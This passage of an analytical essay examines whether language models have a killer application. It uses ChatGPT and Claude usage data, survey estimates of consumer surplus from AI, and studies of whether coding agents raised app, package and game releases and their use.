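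However, VisiCalc's customers had to buy an expensive computer, while ChatGPT's users only had to open a free account, so the number of ChatGPT users is less impressive than it looks. Paying subscribers are a closer comparison. Only 4.5% of US consumers subscribe, but that is more than ten million people, many times the number who bought an Apple II for VisiCalc.

Coding agents pass the third test more convincingly than ChatGPT. Businesses quadrupled their subscriptions to Claude Code between the start of January and February 2026, according to Constellation Research, and some developers in METR's second experiment gave up paid work rather than do half of it without AI. The agents have had less success reaching people beyond enthusiasts, although office workers make up a growing share of Codex users, which suggests this is changing.

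O'Reilly would answer that ChatGPT and coding agents are tools for making products and therefore cannot be the product. But VisiCalc was also a tool for making things, since accountants bought an empty grid and built budgets in it. If a spreadsheet can be a killer application for accountants, a coding agent can presumably be one for programmers. O'Reilly's argument works better against the idea that coding agents are a killer application for everyone else, who want working software but don't particularly want to make it.

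His own candidates do not yet pass the test. No service built on LLMs has obviously led large numbers of people to take up LLMs, as Amazon led his friend to take up computers. Such a case will also become harder to find, because ChatGPT users have already adopted LLMs, and people who use a tax service with an LLM inside it may never know it is there. About half of US consumers still don't report using AI, so a new product could still bring them in. For the other half, the fairer test would be whether a new product wins a great deal of use or money that existing assistants do not already get.

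### What the choice of words changes

If ChatGPT is the killer application, sceptics are wrong to say that language models lack one, because it has a billion users. But they can still ask why there aren't more. In O'Reilly's account, the spreadsheet program VisiCalc set off a rush of new companies, and databases, graphics programs and word processors soon reached ordinary offices. A sceptic who accepts ChatGPT as the VisiCalc of LLMs can ask where the equivalents of those later products are.

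The choice of comparison matters more for predictions. If ChatGPT is like the browser, the most valuable products will probably come from companies that are still small or don't exist yet, and lending money to the current leaders may be risky. If it is like VisiCalc, the assistants will probably keep most of the value, at least for some years.

On either description, a few general assistants and developer tools have most of the users and most of the money. Claude, the third most popular assistant, has a fourteenth as many phone users as ChatGPT, and few new names are entering the rankings below it. This may be partly because a general assistant can already do much of what a specialised app would offer. Investors produced Moore's ranking and Sequoia's list of two, so they can't dismiss the pattern as sceptics' pessimism.

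## Is everyday use mostly a matter of small conveniences?

A person can use ChatGPT every day without doing anything that was impossible before. In one evening, someone might ask it for a recipe that uses up half a cabbage, have it soften an email to a landlord, and ask what a word on a blood test means. A cookbook, a tactful friend and a search engine could have done the same jobs, but ChatGPT does them faster and in one place.

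If most use is like this, that would explain why few new products have followed, even though users' evenings are easier. Bricklin built VisiCalc around one job that mattered a great deal to the people who bought it. Each of the chores above matters only a little, and one general assistant does all of them, so people have little reason to build or buy a separate program for any of them.

If everyday use is mostly a matter of small conveniences, records of what people ask for should contain mostly advice, lookups and redrafting, spread over many kinds of task. The typical user should also put a fairly low value on the whole service, even if it has many users.

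### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is the largest study of ChatGPT conversations. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. No human read the messages. A program removed personal details, and an LLM then answered a fixed set of questions about each message. One question was whether the message was part of paid work, and the LLM was given "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The LLM also gave each message one of 24 detailed labels, such as translation or cooking, which the researchers grouped into seven topics.

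The LLM received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own. Its answers agreed well with human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations, but both were guesses about what the user wanted.

Practical guidance, writing and looking up information together made up nearly 80% of messages, and computer programming only 4.2%. About two thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or summarise text the user had supplied. Users sought information or advice in about 49% of all messages, and asked ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task in 40%. In the other 11% they did neither, as when somebody just wanted to chat.

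OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly, using the same classifier instructions and a sample of a million messages a month. The table shows shares from the October 2026 release, which Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Topic | What it includes | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
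| Writing | Editing, emails, translation, summaries, fiction | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | Making, finding or analysing them | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | Programming, mathematics, data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) classes about another fifth of messages as requests for information, roughly the same share as writing. So advice, information requests and writing still account for roughly seven messages in ten.

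Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total over the same period. On the free plan only about a quarter of messages concern work, as Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes. This does not mean that people gave up using ChatGPT for their jobs. In the earlier study, work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day between June 2024 and June 2025, but their share fell from 47% to 27% because other messages grew even faster. (OpenAI has since enlarged its sample and restated the older months, so the 27% and the 32.2% do not show a recovery.)

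These records fit the convenience view well, but they show what each message was for, not how much it mattered. A request for help the night before an exam counts the same as a request for a funny team name. Tutoring and teaching make up about 10% of messages, and helping a pupil understand fractions is more than a convenience. Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's economic value lies largely in helping people make better decisions, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. They found that requests for information or advice were growing faster than requests to produce something, and that users rated the answers to them more highly. They did not measure whether decisions improved.

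### What people take away from Claude

Anthropic sorts Claude conversations by what they produce, which shows more directly whether anything new comes out of them. The June 2026 edition of its Economic Index found that 93% of conversations produced an identifiable output (Anthropic, 2026), a figure that is high partly because it counts explanations as outputs. Explanations were the most common kind, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work, including apps, made up about a sixth.

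Claude's users include many more programmers than ChatGPT's, so a high share of technical work is expected. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays, and just under half were at weekends. Work conversations most often produced documents, while personal ones most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%). Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at six in the evening as on average, and people tended to ask for sleep advice around five in the morning.

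Use is also spreading out across tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude's website in late 2025 and 19% in February 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This fits the convenience view, since a market of thousands of small uses is hard to serve with one specialised product. But use would also spread out if people were still discovering what a very versatile tool could do, so the trend alone is weak evidence for the convenience view.

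Even scientists seem to use Claude first for routine work. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the 207,049 sessions Anthropic examined for a study of research use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Scientists who answered a survey ranked having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. Still, data analysis is a substantial task, and Anthropic estimates that it takes up 27.6% of researchers' time.

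### What the records leave out

All these figures are biased towards the convenience view because of the data the companies exclude. OpenAI's sample covers only accounts that individuals manage, which leaves out company accounts, and it contains nothing from Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that the sample probably underrepresents business and technical use. The sample also excludes people who have opted out of having their messages used for training, some of whom presumably did so because their work is confidential.

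Technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, probably in part because programmers who used to paste code into ChatGPT now use agents, and their requests have left the sample. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for a decline in some kinds of work. The consumer records now show only what people do without an agent.

Counting messages also understates the use of agents, even where the records include them. Anthropic compared blog posts and articles written in its chat products with those written in Claude Code. The median chat took 13 rounds, and the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt, so a count of messages would give the chat 13 times as much weight. Weighting by computing would shift the count towards larger jobs, because a conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as much computing as the median conversation,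 and a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median.

In a few workplaces, AI agents already work more hours than employees do. At Anthropic the ratio was six to one in August 2026, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic sells agents and has rearranged its work around them, so few other companies will come close to that ratio. But none of those hours would appear in a study of consumer chatbots.

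Outsiders can't easily correct for any of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data. Other researchers must rely on what the labs choose to publish or on public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. The records are therefore good evidence of what ordinary people do with a chatbot, but not of what LLMs do overall.

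### What people would accept to go without AI

Usage records don't measure what everyday use is worth, and neither do sales, because most people pay nothing. Economists instead use consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $30 for a concert ticket and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $10. The whole value of a free product is surplus, and almost none of it appears in GDP, which counts goods and services at their price.

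Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, two economists who study free digital goods, estimate the surplus by asking people whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month starting the next day in exchange for a set amount of money. Each person gets one randomly chosen offer, so nobody has to name a price, which people find hard. The economists then compare how many people would keep AI at each price.

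Slides by Collis give the share of users who preferred to keep AI at each of seven prices. The last column below shows the average value calculated from those shares.

| Payment for a month without AI | Share who would keep AI | Added to the average value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.56 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
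| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

As the monthly offer to give up AI rises from $20 to $55, for example, the share of users who keep it falls from 42.1% to 28.4%. The average is about 35.25%, and multiplying that by the $35 range gives $12.34 per user. The method works because a user who would give up AI for $50, but not for less, refuses every lower offer and so adds $50 to the total. Adding up all the ranges gives about $98 per user per month, the average that Collis uses. He then multiplies by 82.3 million American users and by 12 months to get $97 billion for 2024.

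In a newspaper article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson compare this with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the US that year. On those numbers, users received about 93% of the total value.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 1,908 users in March 2026. They fitted a curve in which the odds of accepting depend on the logarithm of the offer, and cut it off at their highest offer, $500. The average value had risen to $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, that makes $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. The newest estimate, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The average user's valuation fell slightly between March and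 July, so all the growth since March came from new users.

The value is spread very unevenly among users. In March 2026, the median payment users would accept to give up AI for a month was only about $11, up from $2.27 or $3.39 in 2025 (the paper gives both figures). The half of users who value AI least therefore account for at most 58 million × $11.48 × 12, or about $8 billion of the $172 billion. In the table above, the 28% of users who would refuse $55 account for more than nine tenths of the total value.

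The view that everyday use is mostly a matter of small conveniences is about right for the typical user but wrong for a large minority. Most people like having a chatbot but would give it up for a month for the price of a cheap lunch, while about one in eight would refuse $500 to do the same. How often people use AI predicts how much they value it better than anything else the economists measured. Frequent users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', whereas using AI at work added about $9.

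### How far to trust the valuations

The offers were hypothetical, and people often answer differently when they have to act on what they say. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the bias should be similar in each survey, which makes the increase more reliable than the level. People also usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The economists think the amount people demand is the right one to measure here because the respondents already have AI, but it isn't what a company could charge them.

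Other biases lower the estimate. Cutting the curve off at $500 ignores anything the keenest users would demand above that, and a month is a short time to go without something. Respondents may also forget about the AI inside search engines and customer service lines. The total still depends heavily on the few people who refuse large offers. In the table, the range from $150 to $400 contributes half of the average. A few respondents who refuse any offer on principle, or because they doubt it is real, could therefore raise the estimate a lot.

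These valuations are much higher than what people pay. In the first set of answers, 42% of users would have refused $20, yet Moore found that only about one user in ten was paying for a personal subscription in August 2026. Both can be true because the question was about losing the free versions too. Somebody can value a free chatbot at $50 a month and see no reason to pay for a slightly better one. A quarter of the survey's respondents also had access to a paid plan, which is more than the card data would suggest, though this may include plans that employers pay for.

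The question covers all AI tools at once, which matters when looking for a killer application. Respondents used 2.6 tools on average, and those who used several did not give significantly higher valuations, perhaps because the average user can easily replace one assistant with another. Losing only ChatGPT for a month might matter little to most people if they still had Gemini. The $172 billion is the value of having some assistant, and any particular product could add much less to the others.

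### How small benefits add up

If a typical user saved a minute and a half a day, and that time were worth $15 an hour, they would save about 46 minutes a month, worth $11.40. That is almost exactly the median valuation in the 2026 survey. Across all 115 million American users, the same savings would total about a billion hours a year, worth nearly $16 billion.

If the same minutes are divided evenly among twenty chores, such as recipes, awkward emails and printer error messages, help with each chore is worth about 57 cents a month to each user. A company that built an excellent app for one of them could hardly charge for it, and few people would bother to install it. Yet help with each chore is worth nearly $800 million a year across the country. A general assistant can be worth using for all twenty, because the user needs only one account and one habit. People can therefore gain a great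 deal in total without any single new product standing out.

The same calculation gives some idea of how much time keen users might save. At $15 an hour, the average valuation of $124.50 a month corresponds to about 16 minutes a day. Even a valuation this high could come from saving a little time on many chores, so it does not prove that a person is doing something new with AI.

### Whether one person's convenience adds to the total

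Adding up individual benefits assumes that one person's gain does not burden somebody else. Salvaggio (2025), in *Generative AI's Productivity Myth*, argues that it often does. A worker who generates a memo in a minute saves time, but if the memo is vague, colleagues must spend time working out what it means. Salvaggio would call a technology useful only if it makes many people's jobs simpler, not if it just shifts work to others.

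Surveys that ask how much money people would need to give up AI can overstate its benefits. Suppose 100 job applicants each spend five hours writing five cover letters. AI then cuts the time per letter from an hour to ten minutes, and each applicant spends the same five hours writing 30. Employers receive 3,000 letters instead of 500, and at two minutes a letter they spend 100 hours reading instead of 17. There are no more jobs than before. Yet any one applicant would ask for a lot of money to give up AI, because their five letters would be competing against everybody else's 30. The survey would record a large surplus even though applicants and employers, taken together, were worse off.

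Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they leave out effects of this kind, good or bad. These effects probably matter most for writing sent to other people, which makes up some part of the 21% of ChatGPT messages that concern writing. A recipe or an explanation of a blood test places no burden on anyone else, and practical guidance and lookups together make up about half of all messages. Salvaggio's examples also come mainly from offices, where time saved often yields no extra output, but most ChatGPT use now happens outside work. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact total, but not to think it is near zero.

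Some conveniences also leave users better off while lowering measured GDP. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought. If somebody has Claude translate a letter instead of paying a translator, they have the same letter and more money, and GDP is lower by the translator's fee. The translator has lost a sale, so the gain to society depends on what the translator does with the free hour.

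### Results that are not conveniences

The convenience view is clearly wrong as an account of everything LLMs do. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of certain algebraic objects. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Two days earlier Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found a new attack on some lattice problems, though it does not break the current US standards, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). An extra hour with a search engine would not have produced these results.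 But a theorem has no users or subscribers, so it would not appear on a list of popular apps.

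## Has cheaper coding produced more software that people use?

Mike Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, argued that faster programmers should have produced huge numbers of games, websites, phone apps and online services, most of them bad, but could not find them. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, quotes Judge's claim that there should have been "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the main online shop for PC games.

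### Judge's coin flips and charts

Judge had liked coding with AI until he read METR's 2025 trial, in which developers misjudged their own speed. A week before reading it, he had told somebody that AI made him about 25% faster. To find out whether he was fooling himself, he ran a small trial, and usonian (2025) copied his description of it into a forum post. Judge estimated how long each task would take by hand and then flipped a coin. He used AI if it landed heads and worked without it otherwise, and he recorded when he started and finished.

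After six weeks of timings, AI appeared to have slowed Judge down by a median of 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant. He estimated that he would need another four months of timings to learn whether AI helped or hurt him at all. One person's timings are poor evidence of a small effect but better evidence against a large one. Judge points out that a doubling of his speed would have shown up well within six weeks.

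He then looked at charts of new software releases around the world, found them "flat at best", and concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

Searls, another developer, replied within a week that much of this data stopped around March or April 2025, just when coding tools were becoming useful. Even in late summer, few developers were using agents. Searls knew of a manager whose team had unlimited use of Anthropic's models, and not one developer had touched the account in August. Searls had also just built a small program with about three hours of attention over two days. Writing it by hand would have taken weeks, and Searls would not have bothered. Judge was looking for this kind of program, but one that its author would not have written by hand may have few other users.

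### Python packages up to March 2026

Six months after Judge's essay, two researchers at the lab Answer.AI also found almost no sign of an increase in software. *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) examined PyPI, the public library from which programmers download ready-made Python code, called packages. PyPI held about 800,000 packages, and programmers were adding roughly 5,000 to 15,000 a month. The researchers saw no change in the trend after ChatGPT came out, and they attributed the few spikes to spam and malware.

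Anybody can upload a trivial package, so the researchers also measured how often developers updated widely used ones. They took the 15,000 most downloaded packages of December 2025, grouped them by the year each first appeared, and counted the updates to each in its first twelve months. The median was 6 for packages from 2014, 10 for those from 2019, and 13 for those that appeared after ChatGPT. The rise therefore began before AI coding tools existed, and the researchers suspect that programmers' growing use of automated testing and publishing explains much of it. Developers still updated packages less often as the packages aged.

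Gallagher and Dimmendaal then had an LLM classify the packages as about AI or not, and its labels matched their own on 93 of 100 packages. Among the more popular half of the sample, packages about AI had a median of 21 to 26 updates in their first year, while other packages stayed at about 10. Less popular packages about AI showed a smaller increase. So the only large change they found was in software for using AI.

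The paper offers two explanations, which its data cannot separate. People who build AI tools may be the best at using them, or investors may be paying for more work on such tools. The sample contained 185 packages about AI and 1,211 others from 2021, and 423 packages about AI and 727 others from 2024.

The sample favours packages that succeed quickly. A package from 2014 had eleven years to get into the top 15,000, but one from 2024 had less than two, and a package that climbs that fast probably has people working on it constantly. This may account for part of the rise in first-year updates, in which case even less of the rise is due to AI. But the packages from 2024 had all finished their first year by the end of 2025, so these figures also provide little evidence about the agents of 2026.

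In April, Gallagher and Dimmendaal added a note that programmers had created more than 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly double the figure for March 2025. The increase could be more spam, as in earlier spikes, so they were waiting to see whether it would last. By then, however, Apple's App Store was showing a similar jump.

### The App Store count doubles

Most published counts of new iPhone apps come from Sensor Tower and Appfigures, two firms that track app stores. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that the yearly number fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. Developers released 235,800 apps in the first three months of 2026, 84% more than in the same period of 2025. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) gives a total of about 560,000 for the first half of 2026, twice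 as many as in the first half of 2025.

The table shows these totals as monthly averages. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are rough because they are worked back from the growth rates.

| Period | New iPhone apps | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 460,000 | 38,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 280,000 | 47,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 320,000 | 53,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 236,000 | 79,000 |
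| April to June 2026 | 324,000 | 108,000 |

Judge published his essay in the third of these periods, using data that mostly ended during the second. Releases were already rising, but too slowly for much of an increase to appear in a chart ending in the spring.

Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) gives somewhat lower totals, with releases rising from a low of 424,000 in 2023 to 448,000 in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) advises readers to take such firms' reports "with a large grain of salt", but finds this one believable because releases surged just as Anthropic brought out Claude Opus 4.5, which set off a boom in coding with agents. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* supports that timing, reporting that releases in December 2025 were 60% higher than a year earlier, after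 three years with hardly any growth.

Even so, a million apps a year would be only slightly more than the App Store has handled before. According to TweakTown (2026), the record is 890,000, set in 2016, years before coding agents existed, and 2026 is on course to pass it. TechSpot (2026) attributes the earlier boom to trained developers and the current one mainly to people with little or no coding experience, who describe an app in ordinary language and let an AI tool write it. A former head of the App Store has warned that the surge could strain Apple's resources and let malicious apps through.

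The number of new games on Steam, where Judge expected the Tetris clones, grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. GamingOnLinux's *Over 19,000 games have released on Steam in 2025* (2025) gives 14,111 new games in 2023, 18,558 in 2024 and 19,008 by December 2025. Aftermath puts the full 2025 total at over 21,000 and reports a record week of 720 new games. On these figures, releases grew by about a third in 2024, before agents were in wide use, and by about an eighth in 2025. Many games take years to make, so agents probably had little to do with most of the 2025 releases.

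### Four marketplaces and the use of new apps

These release counts don't show whether anyone used the programs. In May 2026, Demirer and colleagues published the most careful attempt so far to measure both releases and use. They covered Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs).

A store's current list leaves out apps that the store or the developer has since removed, so a count based on it would understate how many apps appeared in earlier months. Demirer and colleagues avoided this by licensing weekly copies of Apple's and Google's catalogues going back to 2020 and daily copies of Chrome's, and they collected SourceForge's records themselves. They excluded apps made by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, many of which come preinstalled. They then grouped the remaining apps by the month they first appeared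 and totalled each group's use over its first three months.

| Marketplace | New programs per month | Use in the first three months | Share with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | From 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) to about 100,000 (April 2026) | Flat | Up from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | From 42,000 (January 2025) to about 60,000 (spring 2026) | Flat | Up slightly |
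| Chrome Web Store | From about 5,000 (2023) to about 13,000 (spring 2026) | Falling, as before | Up from 18% to 31% |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No increase | Not reported |

"Almost no audience" means fewer than ten ratings on the App Store, at most about 100 downloads on Google Play, and fewer than ten users on Chrome, all within three months of release.

The App Store result agrees with Sensor Tower's, but releases on the other marketplaces did not simply double when agents arrived. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents, and Demirer and colleagues suggest that extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have helped. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling from over 120,000 a month in 2020 and has recovered to only half that level. Agents can write Android apps as well as iPhone apps, so something other than easier coding must explain part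 of the gap between the two stores. Google also removes many more apps than the other stores, which makes its count noisier.

Demirer and colleagues attribute SourceForge's lack of growth to its developers, who probably use less AI. This would make SourceForge a useful comparison, since it saw no boom while its developers used little AI. But it is also an old site, and people may be publishing new projects elsewhere.

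Total use did not rise with releases on any of the four. More apps shared the same number of ratings or downloads, so the average new app got fewer. Demirer and colleagues use this to rule out three ways in which the extra apps could have made users much better off, including new blockbusters and a "long tail" of niche apps that each have few users but many between them. Either would have raised total use. They contrast this with Reimers and Waldfogel's study of books on Amazon, where new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and a long tail did add value for readers, although average quality fell.

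The remaining possibility is that new apps suit their users better. A runner who replaces a general fitness app with one for hill running uses no more apps than before but may be happier. Demirer and colleagues reject this possibility too. A rising share of new apps failed to reach even a small audience, and they reason that if users had switched to better-suited apps, more apps would have reached one.

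This last argument is weaker than the others because it relies on the share of apps that succeed, which can fall while the number of successful apps rises. In early 2025 the App Store added about 43,000 apps a month, and 21% of them, or about 9,000, got at least ten ratings. By the end of the period only 14% did. That is about 7,500 apps a month at the late 2025 rate of new apps, or about 11,000 at the early 2026 rate. So the monthly number of new iPhone apps that get at least ten ratings could have fallen by a sixth or risen by a quarter.

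The number of new Chrome extensions with at least ten users probably rose clearly. The share of new extensions that reached ten users fell from 82% to 69%, but releases had to grow by only 19% to offset this, and they very likely grew faster. Some people may therefore have found browser extensions that suit them better, although these figures don't prove it.

### Downloads and spending in 2026

Sensor Tower's totals for the whole App Store are consistent with the flat use of new apps. Downloads grew by 3% in 2025 and by 2% in the first half of 2026, while the number of new apps doubled (TechSpot and Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Because these totals include both old and new apps, they account for any users that new apps took from older ones. They don't capture improvements to apps that people already have, because an update doesn't count as a new download.

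The release counts end in June 2026, and the later evidence is financial. In Apple's results for July to September, the chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, described the App Store's performance as "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). He blamed weak demand for mobile games and also pointed to changes in the store's business model in some countries, where courts have forced Apple to open it up. Either could reduce Apple's revenue without changing how much people use new apps, so the flat quarter is only weak evidence about demand, though it makes it unlikely that the new apps caused a large rise in spending.

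### Goedecke's count of small successes

Demirer and colleagues had added up the use of all new apps. In October 2026, Goedecke instead counted how many new projects had passed a certain size, comparing projects from 2022–24 with those from 2025–26. The comparison covers about twenty sources that publish installation counts or similar figures, including app stores, collections of game mods (changes that players make to existing games), and directories of add-ons for particular programs.

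Add-ons suit this purpose because their installation counts are usually public and few of them are about AI. Goedecke wanted to leave out AI tools because the open question is whether AI helps anyone make software for ordinary problems, and the success of AI tools shows only that people want to use AI. Answer.AI's finding that the growth in Python updates was mostly in packages about AI supports this choice.

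The number of new projects rose by 2 to 20 times, depending on the platform. The number of modest successes roughly doubled, but the number of very large ones did not grow. NVDA, a program that reads the screen aloud for blind users, had a bit over twice as many new add-ons with more than 1,000 downloads, but the number with over 10,000 did not grow. HACS, a store of home automation add-ons, had twice as many with over 100 installations, but no more with over 1,000. About 60% more new Steam games got over 100 reviews. Obsidian (a note-taking program), Firefox, Chrome, the 3D graphics program Blender and the mod site Nexus showed the same pattern, while Google Play, WordPress plugins and a few others did not.

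These results are good news for screen-reader users and people who automate their homes, because probably few programmers wrote software for them before. But the results fall short of a killer application. Goedecke counts a HACS add-on as a modest success once it has a hundred installations, and hardly anybody would adopt a new technology to get such an add-on.

Goedecke attributes the doubling to AI mostly because of its timing. Few developers disclose that they use AI, because hobbyists often attack those who do, and Goedecke did not try to sort the projects by whether developers had used it. Some platforms also grew for other reasons. Obsidian stopped requiring an administrator to review each new plugin, which greatly increased the number of plugins, and Goedecke scaled the counts to allow for such growth. The Steam result is the hardest to attribute to agents, since many of the games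 released in 2025 must have been in development for years.

Goedecke works at GitHub, which sells coding tools, and used AI to collect and analyse the data. The code and data are public, so anyone can check them. A writer who wanted to promote AI coding would also be unlikely to stress that it has produced no new hits.

### Why the two studies disagree about small successes

Demirer and colleagues find that a shrinking share of new programs reaches even a small audience, while Goedecke finds that the number of programs with a small audience has doubled. Both can be right. If people publish ten times as many programs and twice as many find an audience, the share that do falls by 80%.

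Both studies cover Google Play and Chrome, and neither finds any growth in success on Google Play. On Chrome, Demirer and colleagues find that total use of new extensions is falling, while Goedecke counts more extensions with a modest number of users. These findings can both be true, because a few popular programs can dominate a total and hide what happens to the rest. Suppose one month's new apps include ten hits with 100,000 ratings each and 1,000 small successes with 200 ratings each, for a total of 1.2 million ratings. If the next month has twice as many small successes but only eight hits, with the same number of ratings per app, the total is still 1.2 million, even though twice as many apps have found a small audience.

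The choice of platforms also matters. On a phone, a new to-do app competes with thousands of others and with the phone's built-in apps, while an add-on that lets a screen reader work with an obscure program may be the only one. If language models help most where almost nobody was writing software before, their effect will show up more in Goedecke's directories than in the big app stores. That would explain why Google Play is one of Goedecke's exceptions, but not why WordPress is another.

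### Ratings, installations and time

Apple does not publish download counts, so Demirer and colleagues used ratings instead for iPhone apps. Most people never rate an app, so one with nine ratings may have hundreds of users, and the 86% of apps with fewer than ten ratings certainly include some that people use. This undercounting matters less for the trend, unless people became more or less likely to leave ratings.

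Installation counts have other faults. Google reports them in ranges such as 1,000 to 5,000, and the researchers mostly used the lower end, so an app that grows from 1,100 to 4,900 installations appears not to have grown. Chrome reports the number of current users, which can fall, and rounds it for larger extensions. Demirer and colleagues used each extension's highest user count to stand in for its total installations. On every platform, someone who installs a program and deletes it a minute later counts as much as someone who opens it every day.

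The two studies treat time differently, which probably affects their results more than these faults do. Demirer and colleagues track every app's use for three months after release. This makes apps released in different months comparable, but it favours those that catch on at once. A product that spreads by word of mouth might need a year. Their data also end in May 2026, so the last apps with three full months of use are those released in February. Their finding of flat use therefore covers only the early part of the increase in new apps and excludes the 324,000 iPhone apps that Sensor Tower counted between April and June.

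Goedecke's windows are longer but uneven. A project from early 2022 has had more than four years to collect installations, while one from the summer of 2026 has had only a few months. Because the newer projects had less time, the doubling of modest successes is more impressive, and the lack of growth in very large successes is less informative, since few projects reach 10,000 users in a few months. Goedecke also suggests that some of today's small tools may need years to grow into large ones.

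The obvious way to test both results is therefore to wait until the middle of 2027 and count the users of apps released in the first half of 2026. If those apps include a long tail or a late hit, it should be visible by then.

### Software that no store lists

The counts all come from places where people publish programs for others to find. Judge's list of what should have appeared also included websites and online services, which need no store. According to TechSpot, AI tools such as Replit and Bolt.new generate complete web applications from a description, and none of the counts include an application that someone puts on their own web address. The counts may therefore miss much of what amateurs make.

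Demirer and colleagues say the most important gap in their data is software for businesses. A company might have an agent write a stock-control program for its warehouse and use it every day, and no marketplace would record it. Marketplaces also wouldn't record the private copies of paid tools that Brown describes. Software like this probably makes up a good deal of what agents produce, since businesses spend the most on agents.

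A program used only in one company's warehouse can save that company a lot of money, but it cannot be a killer application because nobody else can get it.

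## Why do large gains in writing code shrink before release?

By the spring of 2026, developers were publishing about twice as many new iPhone apps as a year earlier, a small increase compared with how much more code coding agents let them write. This is partly because writing code is only the first of several steps in making a program that other people can use.

### From a line of code to a release

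GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, records the steps from writing code to releasing it. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves each small change as a commit, a bundle of edits with a short description that can be undone as a unit. One or more commits make up a pull request, which other people inspect before merging it into the main copy of the program. Pull requests accumulate into a project, which has its own repository, or storage space. When a version is ready for users, the developer packages it as a release, with a version number and a list of changes. Many releases update existing programs, so the number of releases is not the number of new products.

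Economists call the slowest necessary step in a process like this a weak link. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger even though thousands of other parts worked. Charles Jones later used weak links to explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, and in 2026 he applied the idea to AI. In his calculation, if AI fully automates tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, output can grow to at most 1 / (1 − *s*) times its old level. Fully automating coding would therefore let a software company produce at most 25% more software if coding took a fifth of its budget, and at most twice as much if coding took half.

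### What GitHub developers did after adopting AI

Demirer and colleagues, who also made the count of four app marketplaces, tested the weak-link idea using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take an assignment and submit a pull request. Microsoft's records showed when people started using GitHub Copilot. For other tools, the researchers looked for traces in public code, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

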